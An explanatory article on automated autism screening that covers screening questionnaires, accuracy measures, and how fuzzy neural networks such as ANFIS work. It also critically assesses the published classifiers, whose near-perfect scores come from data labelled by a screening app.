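# Autism screening with machine learning and fuzzy neural networks: how reliable it is and what wrong results do

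## What does autism screening do, and how is a screening program judged?

Autism, clinically called autism spectrum disorder, is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour. Autism screening is a quick test, most often a questionnaire, that picks out people who should have a full assessment; it does not settle whether they are autistic. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to automate part of this work with computer programs trained on questionnaire answers, home videos, eye movements or recorded speech. Some of the programs use fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no. Whatever the method, researchers have to check the program's results against clinicians' assessments of the same people.

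Wang, Luo and Wen (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* that no single blood test, biological marker or brain scan can confirm autism. Clinicians instead interview the family, watch the person, read reports from people who know them and use standard rating instruments. They then compare what they learn with written criteria, usually those in the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5-TR.

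Autistic people also differ a great deal from one another. Some speak little or not at all, and others talk fluently. Shaw, Williams and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, found an intellectual disability in 39.6% of the autistic eight-year-olds at 16 US sites in 2022 whose cognitive ability was on record. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), language delay and anxiety often occur alongside autism and can look like it. There is also no sharp line between autistic and non-autistic people. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026), a British report, traits such as social difficulties occur to varying degrees across the whole population, and a diagnosis depends on how severe and persistent they are and how much they affect a person's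 life. Clinicians have to judge this, and two competent clinicians can disagree. A screening program can at best agree with the reference diagnosis, which is the diagnosis by qualified clinicians that its makers check it against.

### A wrong screening result and a false diagnosis

A positive screen means only that a child should be sent for an assessment. If a questionnaire flags a child and a specialist later finds that the child is not autistic, the screening result was wrong and the assessment corrected it. By then, the family may have worried for months and the clinic may have used an appointment. A false diagnosis is a wrong conclusion that a person is or is not autistic. According to the British review, an inaccurate diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment and hide other conditions or the social causes of a person's difficulties.

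Follow-up assessment is better at catching false alarms than missed cases, because a flagged child goes on to an assessment, where someone can catch the mistake, while a child whom the screen misses usually goes home. If a doctor then tells the parents that their child is not autistic because the questionnaire score was low, the doctor has turned a screening error into a false diagnosis without any assessment.

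### The questionnaires

The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends screening every child for autism at 18 and 24 months. One of the best-known tools for that age is the M-CHAT-R/F, a checklist that parents fill in, with follow-up questions about the answers that raised concern. *Use of Machine Learning to Investigate the Quantitative Checklist for Autism* (Tartarisco, Cicceri and colleagues, 2021) describes the M-CHAT-R/F's accuracy in large mixed samples as low to moderate.

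Two shorter forms matter more for the research on classifiers, partly because app users' answers to them make up widely used datasets. The AQ-10 has versions for children, adolescents and adults. Cambridge University's *AQ-10 (Child Version)* (2012) is for parents of children aged 4 to 11 who are already suspected of being autistic and do not have a learning disability. For each of its ten statements, the parent ticks one of four answers, from "definitely agree" to "definitely disagree". Agreeing scores a point on four statements, including that the child often notices small sounds that others miss and that the child finds it hard to make new friends. Disagreeing scores a point on the other six, such as that the child is good at social chit-chat. Under the form's instructions, a total of 6 or more is a reason to consider referring the child to a specialist. The self-report form, *AQ10 Adult*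 (2024), uses the same scoring and cut-off, but some of its statements are different, including one about liking to collect information about categories of things.

"Slightly" and "definitely" count the same. Suppose one mother ticks "slightly" on all ten statements and six of her answers earn a point, so her child reaches the cut-off. Another mother ticks "definitely" throughout, but only five of her answers earn a point, so her child does not reach it. The second child may well have the more obvious difficulties despite the lower score.

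A one-point difference in a screening cut-off can affect who gets referred. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's National Health Service (NHS), had printed the AQ-10 cut-off as "more than 6" when it should have been "6 or above". Punit Shah, a psychologist at the University of Bath, said that autistic people who scored exactly 6 were therefore less likely to get a referral.

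The Q-CHAT-10 is the equivalent for toddlers. It comes from a longer form, the Q-CHAT, on which parents rate 25 behaviours from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 100. The short form keeps ten of these questions and gives one point for each answer towards the more unusual end of the five-step scale. Its cut-off is 3. The questions cover behaviours such as responding to one's name, making eye contact and using gestures.

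### The clinicians' tools

Full assessments often use two instruments. The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS) is a structured session in which a trained examiner watches the person and rates two areas: social communication and interaction, and restricted or repetitive behaviour. It has different modules for people with different amounts of speech. The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) is a long interview with a parent about the person's development and behaviour. Priory, a private British provider, for example, lists the AQ-10 first, then an interview such as the ADI-R, then the ADOS, and finally a report and a meeting to discuss it.

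Diagnostic practice varies more than such a list suggests. Shaw and colleagues found a documented autism test of any kind for 66.5% of autistic eight-year-olds, ranging from 24.7% in New Jersey to 93.5% in Puerto Rico. Some tests are surely missing from the records. Even so, "diagnosed by clinicians" can mean different things in two datasets, and the difference carries over to a classifier trained on them.

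### How common autism is, and how long people wait

The same count gives the usual figure for the United States, 32.2 per 1,000 eight-year-olds in 2022, or one in 31. The rate ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 at the Californian site, and was 3.4 times as high among boys as among girls. Under the count's fairly broad definition, a child counted as autistic if the records held a clinician's diagnostic statement, a school's decision that the child qualified for special education because of autism, or a billing code for autism. Counting only children with a diagnostic statement would give 22.5 per 1,000.

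In 2000 the same surveillance network had found one in 150. The review *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* reports that most researchers attribute the rise to greater awareness, wider criteria and better access to assessment. It estimates that 1 to 2% of children worldwide are autistic.

Assessment services have not kept up with demand, which is the main attraction of automation. The NHS's *Autism Statistics, July 2025 to June 2026* (2026) reports that 294,792 people in England had an open referral for suspected autism in June 2026. Of these, 86.8% had been waiting at least 13 weeks, the period within which they should have had a first appointment. The true number of open referrals is higher, since one provider with 22,900 in May sent no data for June, and the figures leave out community paediatric services. In June, services took on 17,509 new referrals and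 closed 13,492. In Scotland, *Waiting Times and Influencing Factors in Children and Adults Undergoing Assessment* (Maciver, Singh Roy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 408 assessments that 30 teams had completed in 2021 and 2022, and found a median wait of 525 days for children.

The American figures are less complete. Fierce Healthcare reported on a survey of 111 specialist centres in which nearly two-thirds had waits of more than four months. Cognoa, which sells an AI diagnostic tool for autism, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in finding long waits. But hospitals' own records also show long waits, including more than 12 months at Children's National Hospital, according to *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*. Waits are long partly because specialists handle nearly all evaluations. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*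 estimates that primary care accounts for less than 1% of them.

Clinicians can diagnose some children at 18 to 24 months. In the US count of eight-year-olds, the median age at first recorded diagnosis was 47 months, which understates the typical age at diagnosis because the count misses anyone diagnosed later. *Age at Autism Diagnosis in the Norwegian Mother, Father, and Child Cohort*, which followed children for longer, found a mean age of about 12 years, and about 14 for girls.

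How much the delay harms a child is harder to say. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* cites a cohort of 131 children in which those diagnosed before the age of two and a half were three times as likely to improve substantially in core social symptoms as those diagnosed later. This was not a randomised trial, and families who get an early diagnosis may differ from others in ways that also help the child. A faster test would also not shorten the wait for help after diagnosis, which Wojcicki and Wall (2026), in *Medicaid kids with autism are diagnosed at 5*, put at 201 days among American children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

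### How a classifier is made

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups, here autistic and not autistic. Its makers start with measurements of each person, which might be 25 questionnaire answers or the path of the eyes across a screen. They give each person a label, ideally the reference diagnosis. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Because a program can do well on its training examples by memorising them, the makers then test it on people they left out of training. Tartarisco and colleagues, for example, had full Q-CHAT answers for 259 young Italian children, 137 of them autistic. They used fivefold cross-validation, in which they split the children into five groups, trained the program on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had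 served once as the test. The finished classifier gives each new child a score, and the makers choose a threshold above which it flags the child.

A lower threshold catches more autistic children but wrongly flags more children who are not autistic, so choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept. Lowering it is sometimes a bad trade. *Investigating the Predictive Validity of the Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* reports that a cut-off below the usual 39 points on the full Q-CHAT identified few additional autistic children and wrongly flagged many more who were not autistic.

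### The measures of accuracy

Suppose a program screens 100 children, and specialists then assess all of them, whatever the program's result. The counts here are invented.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Five of the usual measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of autistic people whom the tool flags: 36 of 40, or 90%.
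- Specificity is the share of non-autistic people whom the tool does not flag: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact autistic: 36 of 51, or 71%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are in fact not autistic: 45 of 49, or 92%.
- Accuracy is the share of all people whom the tool sorts correctly: 36 plus 45 out of 100, or 81%.

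Sensitivity is the share of autistic children the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-autistic children it doesn't flag. A parent who has received a result needs the predictive values, which give the probability that a positive or negative result is correct. These change with the proportion of autistic children in the group screened, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

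The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is calculated from the scores themselves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen autistic child has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-autistic child. The 40 and 60 children above form 2,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the autistic child scores higher in 2,160 of them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. Because the AUC covers all thresholds at once, it doesn't show how the tool performs at the one a clinic uses. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the program's stated probabilities are right. If they are, about 70% of the children to whom the program gives a 70% chance of being autistic should turn out to be autistic.

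Allison, Auyeung and Baron-Cohen (2012), in *Toward brief “Red Flags” for autism screening*, picked the ten best questions from each longer questionnaire and reported how well those questions separated autistic volunteers from a comparison group.

| Form | Autistic / comparison | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ-10 child | 432 / 940 | 6 | 95% | 97% | 94% |
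| AQ-10 adolescent | 162 / 475 | 6 | 93% | 95% | 86% |
| AQ-10 adult | 449 / 838 | 6 | 88% | 91% | 85% |
| Q-CHAT-10 | 126 / 754 | 3 | 91% | 89% | 58% |

The toddler form has a much lower predictive value than the child form, partly because its specificity is lower and partly because only one in seven toddlers in the sample was autistic, compared with nearly one in three older children. In an ordinary population, about one child in 31 would be autistic.

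The autistic participants were also volunteers from a research database who already had a diagnosis, unlike the patients a family doctor has to screen. Results from other studies are more mixed. In *Prevalence and Clinical Correlates of Autistic Traits Across Eating Disorder Diagnoses*, the AQ-10 identified 69% of the patients with restrictive eating disorders who had an autism diagnosis. *Popular autism screening tool is unreliable, study suggests* (Anthes, 2020) describes an analysis of 6,595 adults from 104 countries in which the ten answers barely correlated and fell into four clusters, as if the form measured four separate things. Aja Murray, a psychologist at Edinburgh who was not involved in the work, thought some of the statistical methods could have made the form look less reliable than it is. Shah, who led the analysis, still did not want to discard the AQ-10, since there was no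 good replacement.

Published figures can be mislabeled. Tartarisco and colleagues give a formula for "specificity/PPV" that divides the number of children correctly flagged by the total number flagged. This is the formula for positive predictive value, which would be 71% in the invented table, where the specificity is 75%. They also cite an earlier analysis of the same children with an accuracy of 89.5%, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 78%. No single test can produce those three numbers, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and has to lie between them. The 89.5% is probably an AUC.

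Accuracy is even more misleading when one group is much larger than the other. About 32 of every 1,000 American eight-year-olds are autistic. A program that flags no children is right about the other 968, so its accuracy is 96.8% even though its sensitivity is zero.

Real studies have had the opposite imbalance. In 2012 Dennis Wall and colleagues built one of the first autism classifiers from ADOS records. Wang and colleagues list the sample for its main analysis as 612 autistic people and 15 others. A classifier that labeled everyone in that sample autistic would have been 97.6% accurate, with a specificity of zero. Fifteen people are also too few to measure specificity precisely, because misclassifying one of them lowers it by almost seven percentage points.

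Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a partial remedy because a program that flags everybody scores only 50%. Duda and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 90.2% when they retested Wall's classifier in 2014. But this measure does not make up for having too few people in one group. The analysis that Wang and colleagues took from the retest covered 789 autistic children and only 18 who were not autistic.

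## How does a fuzzy neural network classify a child?

A fuzzy neural network starts from measurements of a child's behaviour, such as how often the child answers to her name. It converts each measurement into a number from 0 to 1 that shows how well a description like "rarely answers to name" fits the child. If-then rules that can be partly true combine these numbers, and the network merges the rules' results into a single score. As with other classifiers, training adjusts some or all of the network's internal numbers to fit the labels in the training data.

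### Fuzzy sets

The fuzzy part comes from Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) observed that many of the classes people reason with have no exact test for membership. Dogs are animals and rocks are not, but he thought the status of starfish and bacteria was ambiguous, and nobody can name the height at which a man becomes tall. Ordinary mathematical sets don't allow for such borderline cases, because an object is either in a set or out of it. In a fuzzy set, a membership function gives each object a degree of membership between 0 (entirely out) and 1 (entirely in). For "numbers much greater than 1", Zadeh proposed a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a function "precise, albeit subjective". Each degree is an exact number, but someone else could just as reasonably have chosen 0.4 for the number 10.

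In 1980, Zadeh counted medical diagnosis among the uses of his theory. Autism seems a good candidate because autistic traits come in degrees, and a form like the AQ-10 loses most of that detail by scoring each answer 0 or 1. The other advantage is that people can, in principle, read the network's rules. In *An intelligent Bayesian hybrid approach to help autism diagnosis*, De Campos Souza, Guimaraes and colleagues (2021) built their network partly so that experts could learn about autism from its rules.

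### A worked example

Suppose observers record that a small boy answers 0.4 of the calls by name and looks at the face of whoever is talking to him 0.3 of the time. These figures and the rules below are invented.

The designer uses one definition of "low" for both behaviours. Any share up to 0.2 is low to degree 1. Above that, the degree falls in a straight line to 0 at a share of 0.7. The degree of "high" is 1 minus the degree of "low". The boy's answering is therefore low to degree (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6 and high to degree 0.4. His looking at faces is low to degree 0.8 and high to degree 0.2.

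Four rules cover the possible combinations of low and high. If both shares are low, the output is 1, which stands for autistic. If both are high, the output is 0. If one is low and the other high, the output is 0.5. All four rules apply to this boy to some extent. A rule's strength is the degree to which its whole condition is true, which the designer calculates here by multiplying the degrees to which its two parts are true.

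| Answers to name | Looks at faces | Strength | Rule's output | Strength × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.6) | Low (0.8) | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Low (0.6) | High (0.2) | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| High (0.4) | Low (0.8) | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| High (0.4) | High (0.2) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

The system combines the outputs into a single number by taking their average, weighted by the strengths. The strengths add up to 1 here, so the score is 0.70.

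With a sharp cut-off at 0.45, where the degree of "low" is one half, both of the boy's shares would count as low, and he would score 1 instead. He would still score 1 if he had answered 44% of the calls, but only 0.5 if he had answered 46%. Under the fuzzy rules, the same difference lowers his score from 0.66 to 0.64.

Multiplication is one way to express "and". Zadeh's basic definition uses the minimum of the two degrees, though he also defined the product. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, call the product a popular alternative, because the minimum makes fuzzy systems harder to analyse. With the minimum, the four strengths become 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. They now add up to 1.4, so the system has to divide by that total, which gives the boy a score of 0.64 instead of 0.70.

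The Sugeno model, in which each rule's output is a number or a formula, uses a weighted average to get the final number. In the older Mamdani model, each rule's output is a fuzzy set, such as "strong signs of autism". The system cuts each set off at the strength of its rule, lays the sets over one another and usually takes the centre of gravity of the combined shape. Jang and Sun list several other ways to get a number from this shape and note that only experiments can show how they compare. Prasad and Shukla (2023) used Mamdani rules for their autism classifier in *Interpretable Fuzzy System for Early Detection Autism Spectrum Disorder*.

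Where the categories begin and end matters more than any of this. If the point where "low" ends moves from 0.7 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the boy's answering is low to degree 0.33 and his looking at faces to degree 0.67. The rules for two low shares and two high shares each have a strength of 0.22, and the two mixed rules together have 0.56. His score falls to 0.50, although his behavior is the same. A clinic that flags children at 0.6 or above would refer him under the wider definition of "low" but not under the narrower one.

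Both definitions are consistent with ordinary language. The words "rarely answers to name" don't specify whether they stop applying at 0.5 or at 0.7, so somebody has to choose that point or fit it to data from children whose diagnosis is known. The clinic's threshold also brings back a sharp line at the end, since it separates a child who scores 0.59 from one who scores 0.61. Zadeh suggested using two levels instead. An object belongs to the set if its degree of membership is above the upper level, does not belong if it is below the lower one, and has an indeterminate status in between.

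### Why 0.70 is not a 70% chance

The observers know that the boy answered 0.4 of the calls, and the degree of 0.6 describes how well the word "low" fits that figure. Zadeh called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical in nature" and meant them for cases where the difficulty is a missing definition rather than a random event. Jang and Sun add that two people may draw very different membership functions for the same word, such as "cold", without any randomness involved.

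Degrees of membership also combine differently from probabilities. The probability that something both happens and does not happen is always 0, but the boy's answering is "low and not low" to degree 0.24 with the product and 0.4 with the minimum. Those degrees reasonably describe a borderline case, but they would make no sense as probabilities. Even with probabilities, multiplying the chances of two behaviours gives the chance of both only if the behaviours are independent, and answering to one's name and looking at faces surely are not.

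Among children who score 0.70, the share who are autistic might be 20% or 90%. That share would usually be larger in a specialist clinic than in a nursery, even though the same behaviour gets the same score in both. A deaf child who is not autistic may answer none of the calls, which counts as "low" to degree 1. So a clinic that wants to set its threshold by probability first has to calibrate the scores against known diagnoses.

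### How ANFIS learns the edges

In 1993 Jyh-Shing Roger Jang published a method for fitting fuzzy rules to data, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, or ANFIS. It arranges the calculation above in five layers, which Jang and Sun describe in their review. With the boy's figures, they work like this:

1. The membership layer computes the degrees 0.6 and 0.4 for answering and 0.8 and 0.2 for looking at faces.
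2. The rule layer multiplies them in pairs, which gives the strengths 0.48, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.08.
3. The normalising layer divides each strength by the total. Here the total is 1, so nothing changes.
4. The output layer for the rules multiplies each strength by that rule's output, which gives 0.48, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.
5. The final layer adds these up to 0.70.

In the usual version of ANFIS, each rule outputs p times the share of calls answered, plus q times the share of time spent looking at faces, plus r. Each rule has its own values of p, q and r. The worked example is the simpler case in which p and q are zero.

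Training alternates between finding two kinds of numbers, those that set the shapes of the membership functions and the outputs of the rules. The forward pass keeps the membership functions fixed and finds the rule outputs. The boy's score is then 0.48a + 0.12b + 0.32c + 0.08d, where a, b, c and d are the unknown rule outputs. Every other child in the training set has a similar sum, which should equal 1 if the child is autistic and 0 if not. No set of outputs will give every child the correct score, so the program uses least squares, a standard calculation that finds in a single step the outputs with the smallest total squared error.

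In the backward pass, the program keeps the rule outputs fixed and adjusts the membership functions by gradient descent. It calculates whether moving each edge slightly would increase or reduce the error, then moves the edge a small step in the direction that reduces it. Suppose clinicians have diagnosed the boy as autistic, so his score should be 1, and the program adjusts only the edge where "low" ends. Raising this edge by 0.01 raises his score by about 0.006. If the program takes a step equal to a tenth of the slope of the squared error, the edge moves from 0.70 to 0.736 and his score rises to 0.72. If the clinicians had found that he was not autistic, the same calculation would have moved the edge down to 0.616 and his score to 0.64. Over many rounds, the edge settles at a position that depends on the labels of all the training children, including any wrong labels.

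Jang and Sun estimate that training would take ten times as long without the least-squares step. They tested ANFIS by having it predict a chaotic series of numbers six steps ahead from four earlier values. A version with 16 rules and 104 adjustable numbers had about a third of the error of an ordinary neural network with roughly 540. That is a good result, but an equation had generated the series and every training example came with an exact right answer, two advantages that data about children lack.

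ANFIS also becomes harder to train reliably as the number of questions grows. If every input has two membership functions and every combination gets a rule, ten inputs need 1,024 rules. If each rule's output is a formula with eleven numbers, the program has to fit 11,264 numbers. The full 25-question Q-CHAT would need more than 33 million rules, and the Italian study of that questionnaire had 259 children. A network with far more adjustable numbers than children can easily memorise the training labels, including any that are wrong. This is called overfitting.

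*Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, MathWorks' documentation for a widely used program, recommends checking the network against separate validation data during training. If the validation error starts to rise, the user keeps the membership functions from the point where it was lowest. This prevents some overfitting but doesn't change the number of rules.

### A network for autism questionnaires

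The network of de Campos Souza and colleagues has three layers. It groups similar people together and makes one rule per group, which avoids the very large number of rules needed to cover every combination of descriptions.

The grouping extends a method called fuzzy c-means, in which a person belongs to every group to some degree and the degrees add up to 1. In the most common setting, the degree is inversely proportional to the squared distance from the group's centre. If there are two groups, someone twice as far from one centre as from the other gets degrees of 0.2 and 0.8. The Bayesian version gives prior probabilities to the degrees, the centres and the number of groups, then searches for their most probable values given the data. The designer therefore does not have to fix the number of groups in advance. The grouping ignores the labels, so a person's degree in a group is not the chance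 that the person is autistic, even though the method uses probabilities.

Each centre then supplies a bell-shaped membership function for every input. The second layer joins these into rules with "and" neurons, in which each condition has a weight between 0 and 1. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the membership degrees and w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, the strength of a rule is

z = (w₁ + a₁ − w₁a₁) × (w₂ + a₂ − w₂a₂) × …

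Inside the brackets is the probabilistic sum, a fuzzy form of "or", and the product joins the brackets. Take a condition that is true to degree 0.6:

| Weight | Value of the bracket | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | The condition counts in full |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | The condition counts less |
| 1 | 1 | The condition drops out |

The bracket equals the membership degree when the weight is 0, and equals 1 regardless of the degree when the weight is 1, in which case it doesn't change the product.

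De Campos Souza and colleagues write that experts can leave out conditions with a weight close to 0 when they look at the rules, which would make the rules shorter and easier to read. Under their own formula, this would delete the conditions that matter most and keep the ones that have no effect. They also call the weight the "impact" of a condition, so readers will take a higher weight to mean more importance. If the program follows the formula, the mistake does not change how the network classifies anyone, but it undermines the explanations, which were a main reason for using fuzzy rules.

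A reader learns little about autism from these weights, even after getting the direction right, because the program draws them at random and never fits them to the data. The approach comes from extreme learning machines, which are networks with random inner weights and a fitted output layer. It is fast and can classify well, because some of the many random rules will probably be useful.

The program next removes most of the rules. It draws repeated random samples from the training data and fits the output weights on each sample, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to exactly zero. It keeps a rule only if its weight is nonzero in a large share of the samples, typically 90 to 95%. In one run, this reduced 200 rules to 17. The program then uses least squares to compute the final output weights for the remaining rules.

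| Part of the network | ANFIS | The autism network |
|---|---|---|
| Membership functions | Gradient descent, using the labels | Centres from grouping, without the labels; widths between 0.1 and 1 |
| Weights of conditions within a rule | None | Random |
| Choice of rules | Usually every combination | Repeated sampling with a penalty, using the labels |
| Rule outputs | Least squares, using the labels | Least squares, using the labels |

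A single output neuron adds up the weighted rule strengths. It passes them through a function called leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and here shrinks negative ones to a hundredth of their size. The network classifies the child as autistic if the total is positive and as not autistic if it is negative. If the function acts on the finished total, it cannot change the sign, so it doesn't affect the answer. Either way, the network gives only a yes or no, and a parent would not learn whether the child was close to the cutoff.

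The membership degrees also added little at the input. The network reached accuracies above 94% on questionnaires from a screening app, where each of the ten answers is recorded as yes or no. A membership function for such an answer can produce only two degrees, one for "yes" and one for "no", and a two-line table could do the same. The argument that autistic traits come in degrees is sound, but the scoring had removed those degrees before the network received the data.

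Some other inputs suit fuzzy sets even less. De Campos Souza and colleagues converted text entries into consecutive numbers based on "their economic relevance in the world". If they did this for countries, a bell-shaped function would treat adjacent countries in the ranking as similar, and there is no reason to expect that to help recognise autism. Age is one of the few inputs that fits fuzzy sets such as "young" and "very young".

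### Logistic regression and ordinary neural networks

Logistic regression is a simpler alternative. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. For ten questions, it has eleven numbers to fit. These are chosen to give good probabilities, so the output is meant to estimate the chance that a person is autistic, but its makers still have to check it on new people.

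If ANFIS is trained on plenty of examples labelled 0 or 1, least squares pulls a child's score towards the share of autistic children among those with similar measurements. The score can still fall below 0 or above 1, however. A system with hand-picked edges and outputs, like the one in the worked example, has no such link to the data.

The rules can also contribute less than they appear to. With the product for "and", the four rules in the worked example always give the plain average of the two "low" degrees, so 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.70, and 0.33 and 0.67 give 0.50. The rules do more than average if the designer changes the output for mixed cases from 0.5 to 0.2. The boy's score is then 0.57, and a child needs to be low on both behaviours to score near 1. But logistic regression can represent a similar pattern if its designer adds the product of the two measurements as a third input. The extra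 numbers in a fuzzy network are useful only when such combinations matter and there are enough children to fit them.

An ordinary neural network learns combinations of inputs without anyone specifying them. Each unit in its hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, and the next layer does the same with the results. The weights usually start random, and a unit need not correspond to anything a parent or doctor would recognise. According to Jang and Sun, the advantage of a fuzzy system is that an expert can write the first version in words, which is then refined using data. A clinician could start with the condition "if the child rarely answers and rarely looks at faces", which would be hard to express as weights in an ordinary network.

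Jang and Sun point out that a Sugeno fuzzy system with constant rule outputs is equivalent, under minor conditions, to a radial basis function network, an established kind of neural network in which each unit responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre. Calling such a network fuzzy does not make it any better at recognising autism. The fuzzy version differs only if people can still read its units as descriptions after training, and often they can't.

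### Keeping the rules readable

Training a fuzzy network on data can make it harder to interpret. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) describes how the membership functions of ANFIS often lose their meaning in training and take on overlapping or irregular shapes. Suppose gradient descent moves the upper end of "low" in the worked example to 0.95. A child who answers nine calls out of ten would then still count as slightly "low" on answering. This change might well reduce the error on the training children, but no parent would use the word that way. The same paper calls a system with hundreds of rules "essentially a black box". *A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments* (2026) proposes picking out the few most influential rules so that people can read them, although the rules left out still contribute to the score.

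*Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) deals with the problem during training. It adds a third pass to the usual two in ANFIS, which moves the centres of neighbouring fuzzy sets towards a chosen separation so that "low" and "medium" do not merge. The researchers trained 5,032 models on nine public datasets, and their method consistently reached the chosen separation while its accuracy remained competitive. The tasks were to predict quantities, not to sort people into groups. Even when "low" and "medium" are well separated, both can be in the wrong place.

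Straight-line functions like "low" are easy to explain, but they have corners, at 0.2 and 0.7 in the example, where the slope that gradient descent needs is undefined. *SoftTri* (Sarani, Ardakanian and Mousavi, 2026) rounds off the corners of triangular functions and lets the designer set how sharp they remain. In tests on mathematical curves and on noise measurements from aerofoils, the rounded functions consistently did better than ordinary triangles and about as well as, or better than, bell-shaped ones. However, they dip slightly below zero just outside the triangle, and a membership degree should not be negative.

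In *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, Hostetter and Chi (2025) go further by learning the rules and the membership functions together. Their network starts with random rules, rewires them based on its performance, and adds a new description when no existing one fits an input. They can also set the strength of negligible rules to exactly zero, so that perhaps three of 2,056 rules are active at a time and a person has to read only those. They joined the network to a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, and trained the combined network to play the video game *DOOM*.

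The same combination could in principle work on videos of children, but the rules would be harder to understand. In the worked example, they refer to answering and looking, which an observer can count. Behind an image network, they would refer to features that the network constructed itself, and a doctor couldn't interpret a condition such as "if feature 212 is high". *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (2026), a paper on shipping, places a fuzzy classifier on top of a feature extractor in this way and trains a separate fuzzy decision tree to explain the predictions in readable rules. The tree only imitates the classifier, so the clear reason it gives for a particular case may not be the one behind the prediction.

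## What do near-perfect scores on questionnaire data show?

Programs that classify people from ten questionnaire answers often reach accuracies above 90%, and some come close to 100%. Many of them were trained on records labelled by an app rather than a clinician. The app added up the same ten answers and recorded whether the total passed a cut-off. High accuracy on such data means that the program can reproduce the app's scoring, which is weak evidence that it can recognise autism.

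### Fuzzy systems for autism

Work on fuzzy systems for autism goes back at least to 2008, when Arthi and Tamilarasi published a neuro-fuzzy system for predicting it. Later researchers tried fuzzy cognitive maps, in which weighted arrows connect the symptoms to one another and to the diagnosis. Al-diabat (2018) wrote in *Fuzzy Data Mining for Autism Classification of Children* that a lack of data slowed progress. More data became available in December 2017, when Fadi Thabtah released records from his screening app, ASDTests. *Autism Screening Adult* (Thabtah, 2017) contains the answers of 704 adults, and similar files cover children and adolescents.

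Al-diabat obtained a larger version of the children's file, with 509 children aged 4 to 11. The label was the app's own result, "yes" for the 257 children who scored more than 6 and "no" for the other 252. He used FURIA, an algorithm that learns if-then rules and then makes the sharp cut-offs in their numerical conditions gradual. It produced 29 rules, with a reported accuracy of 91.35%, a sensitivity of 91.40% and a specificity of 88.09%. These percentages don't quite match the error counts in the same paper. FURIA missed 14 children and wrongly flagged 33, which gives an accuracy of 90.8%, a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 86.9%.

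Prasad and Shukla reported an average accuracy of 91% for their Mamdani rules. They also used two numerical indices to rate how readable the rules were.

*Hybrid Intelligent Model for Prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* (2025), a preprint on an ANFIS model, describes its 5,000 records both as questionnaires from a teaching hospital in Enugu, Nigeria, and as "synthetic data". The label is supposed to be whether the child has an autism diagnosis. In the ten sample records printed in the preprint, all five boys are labelled autistic and none of the five girls is. Every boy is also older than every girl and has a higher score for social interaction. Sex, age or the social score alone would therefore be enough to classify all ten children correctly.

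The social score is meant to measure ability, yet the autistic children in these ten records have the higher scores. The scale may be reversed, and ten records may be a poor sample of 5,000. But if the rest are like these, the model has learned how somebody made up the data. The preprint's finding that sensitivity to pain is one of the most important signs of autism would then also reflect how the data were made up.

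### What the fuzzy neural network scored

De Campos Souza and colleagues used the app's records of 292 children, 104 adolescents and 701 adults. The app had labelled 141 of the children, 63 of the adolescents and 189 of the adults as autistic. For each age group, the researchers trained their network on 70% of the people, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 30 times. They did the same with six other classifiers. The table gives the average accuracies.

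| Classifier | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their fuzzy neural network | 98.73% | 94.32% | 97.28% |
| An older fuzzy neural network | 73.63% | 81.50% | 95.57% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.82% | 93.35% | 96.51% |
| Ordinary neural network | 99.05% | 90.28% | 99.91% |
| Support vector machine | 98.67% | 89.26% | 94.21% |
| Decision tree | 94.86% | 89.13% | 91.86% |
| Random tree | 91.61% | 87.88% | 95.30% |

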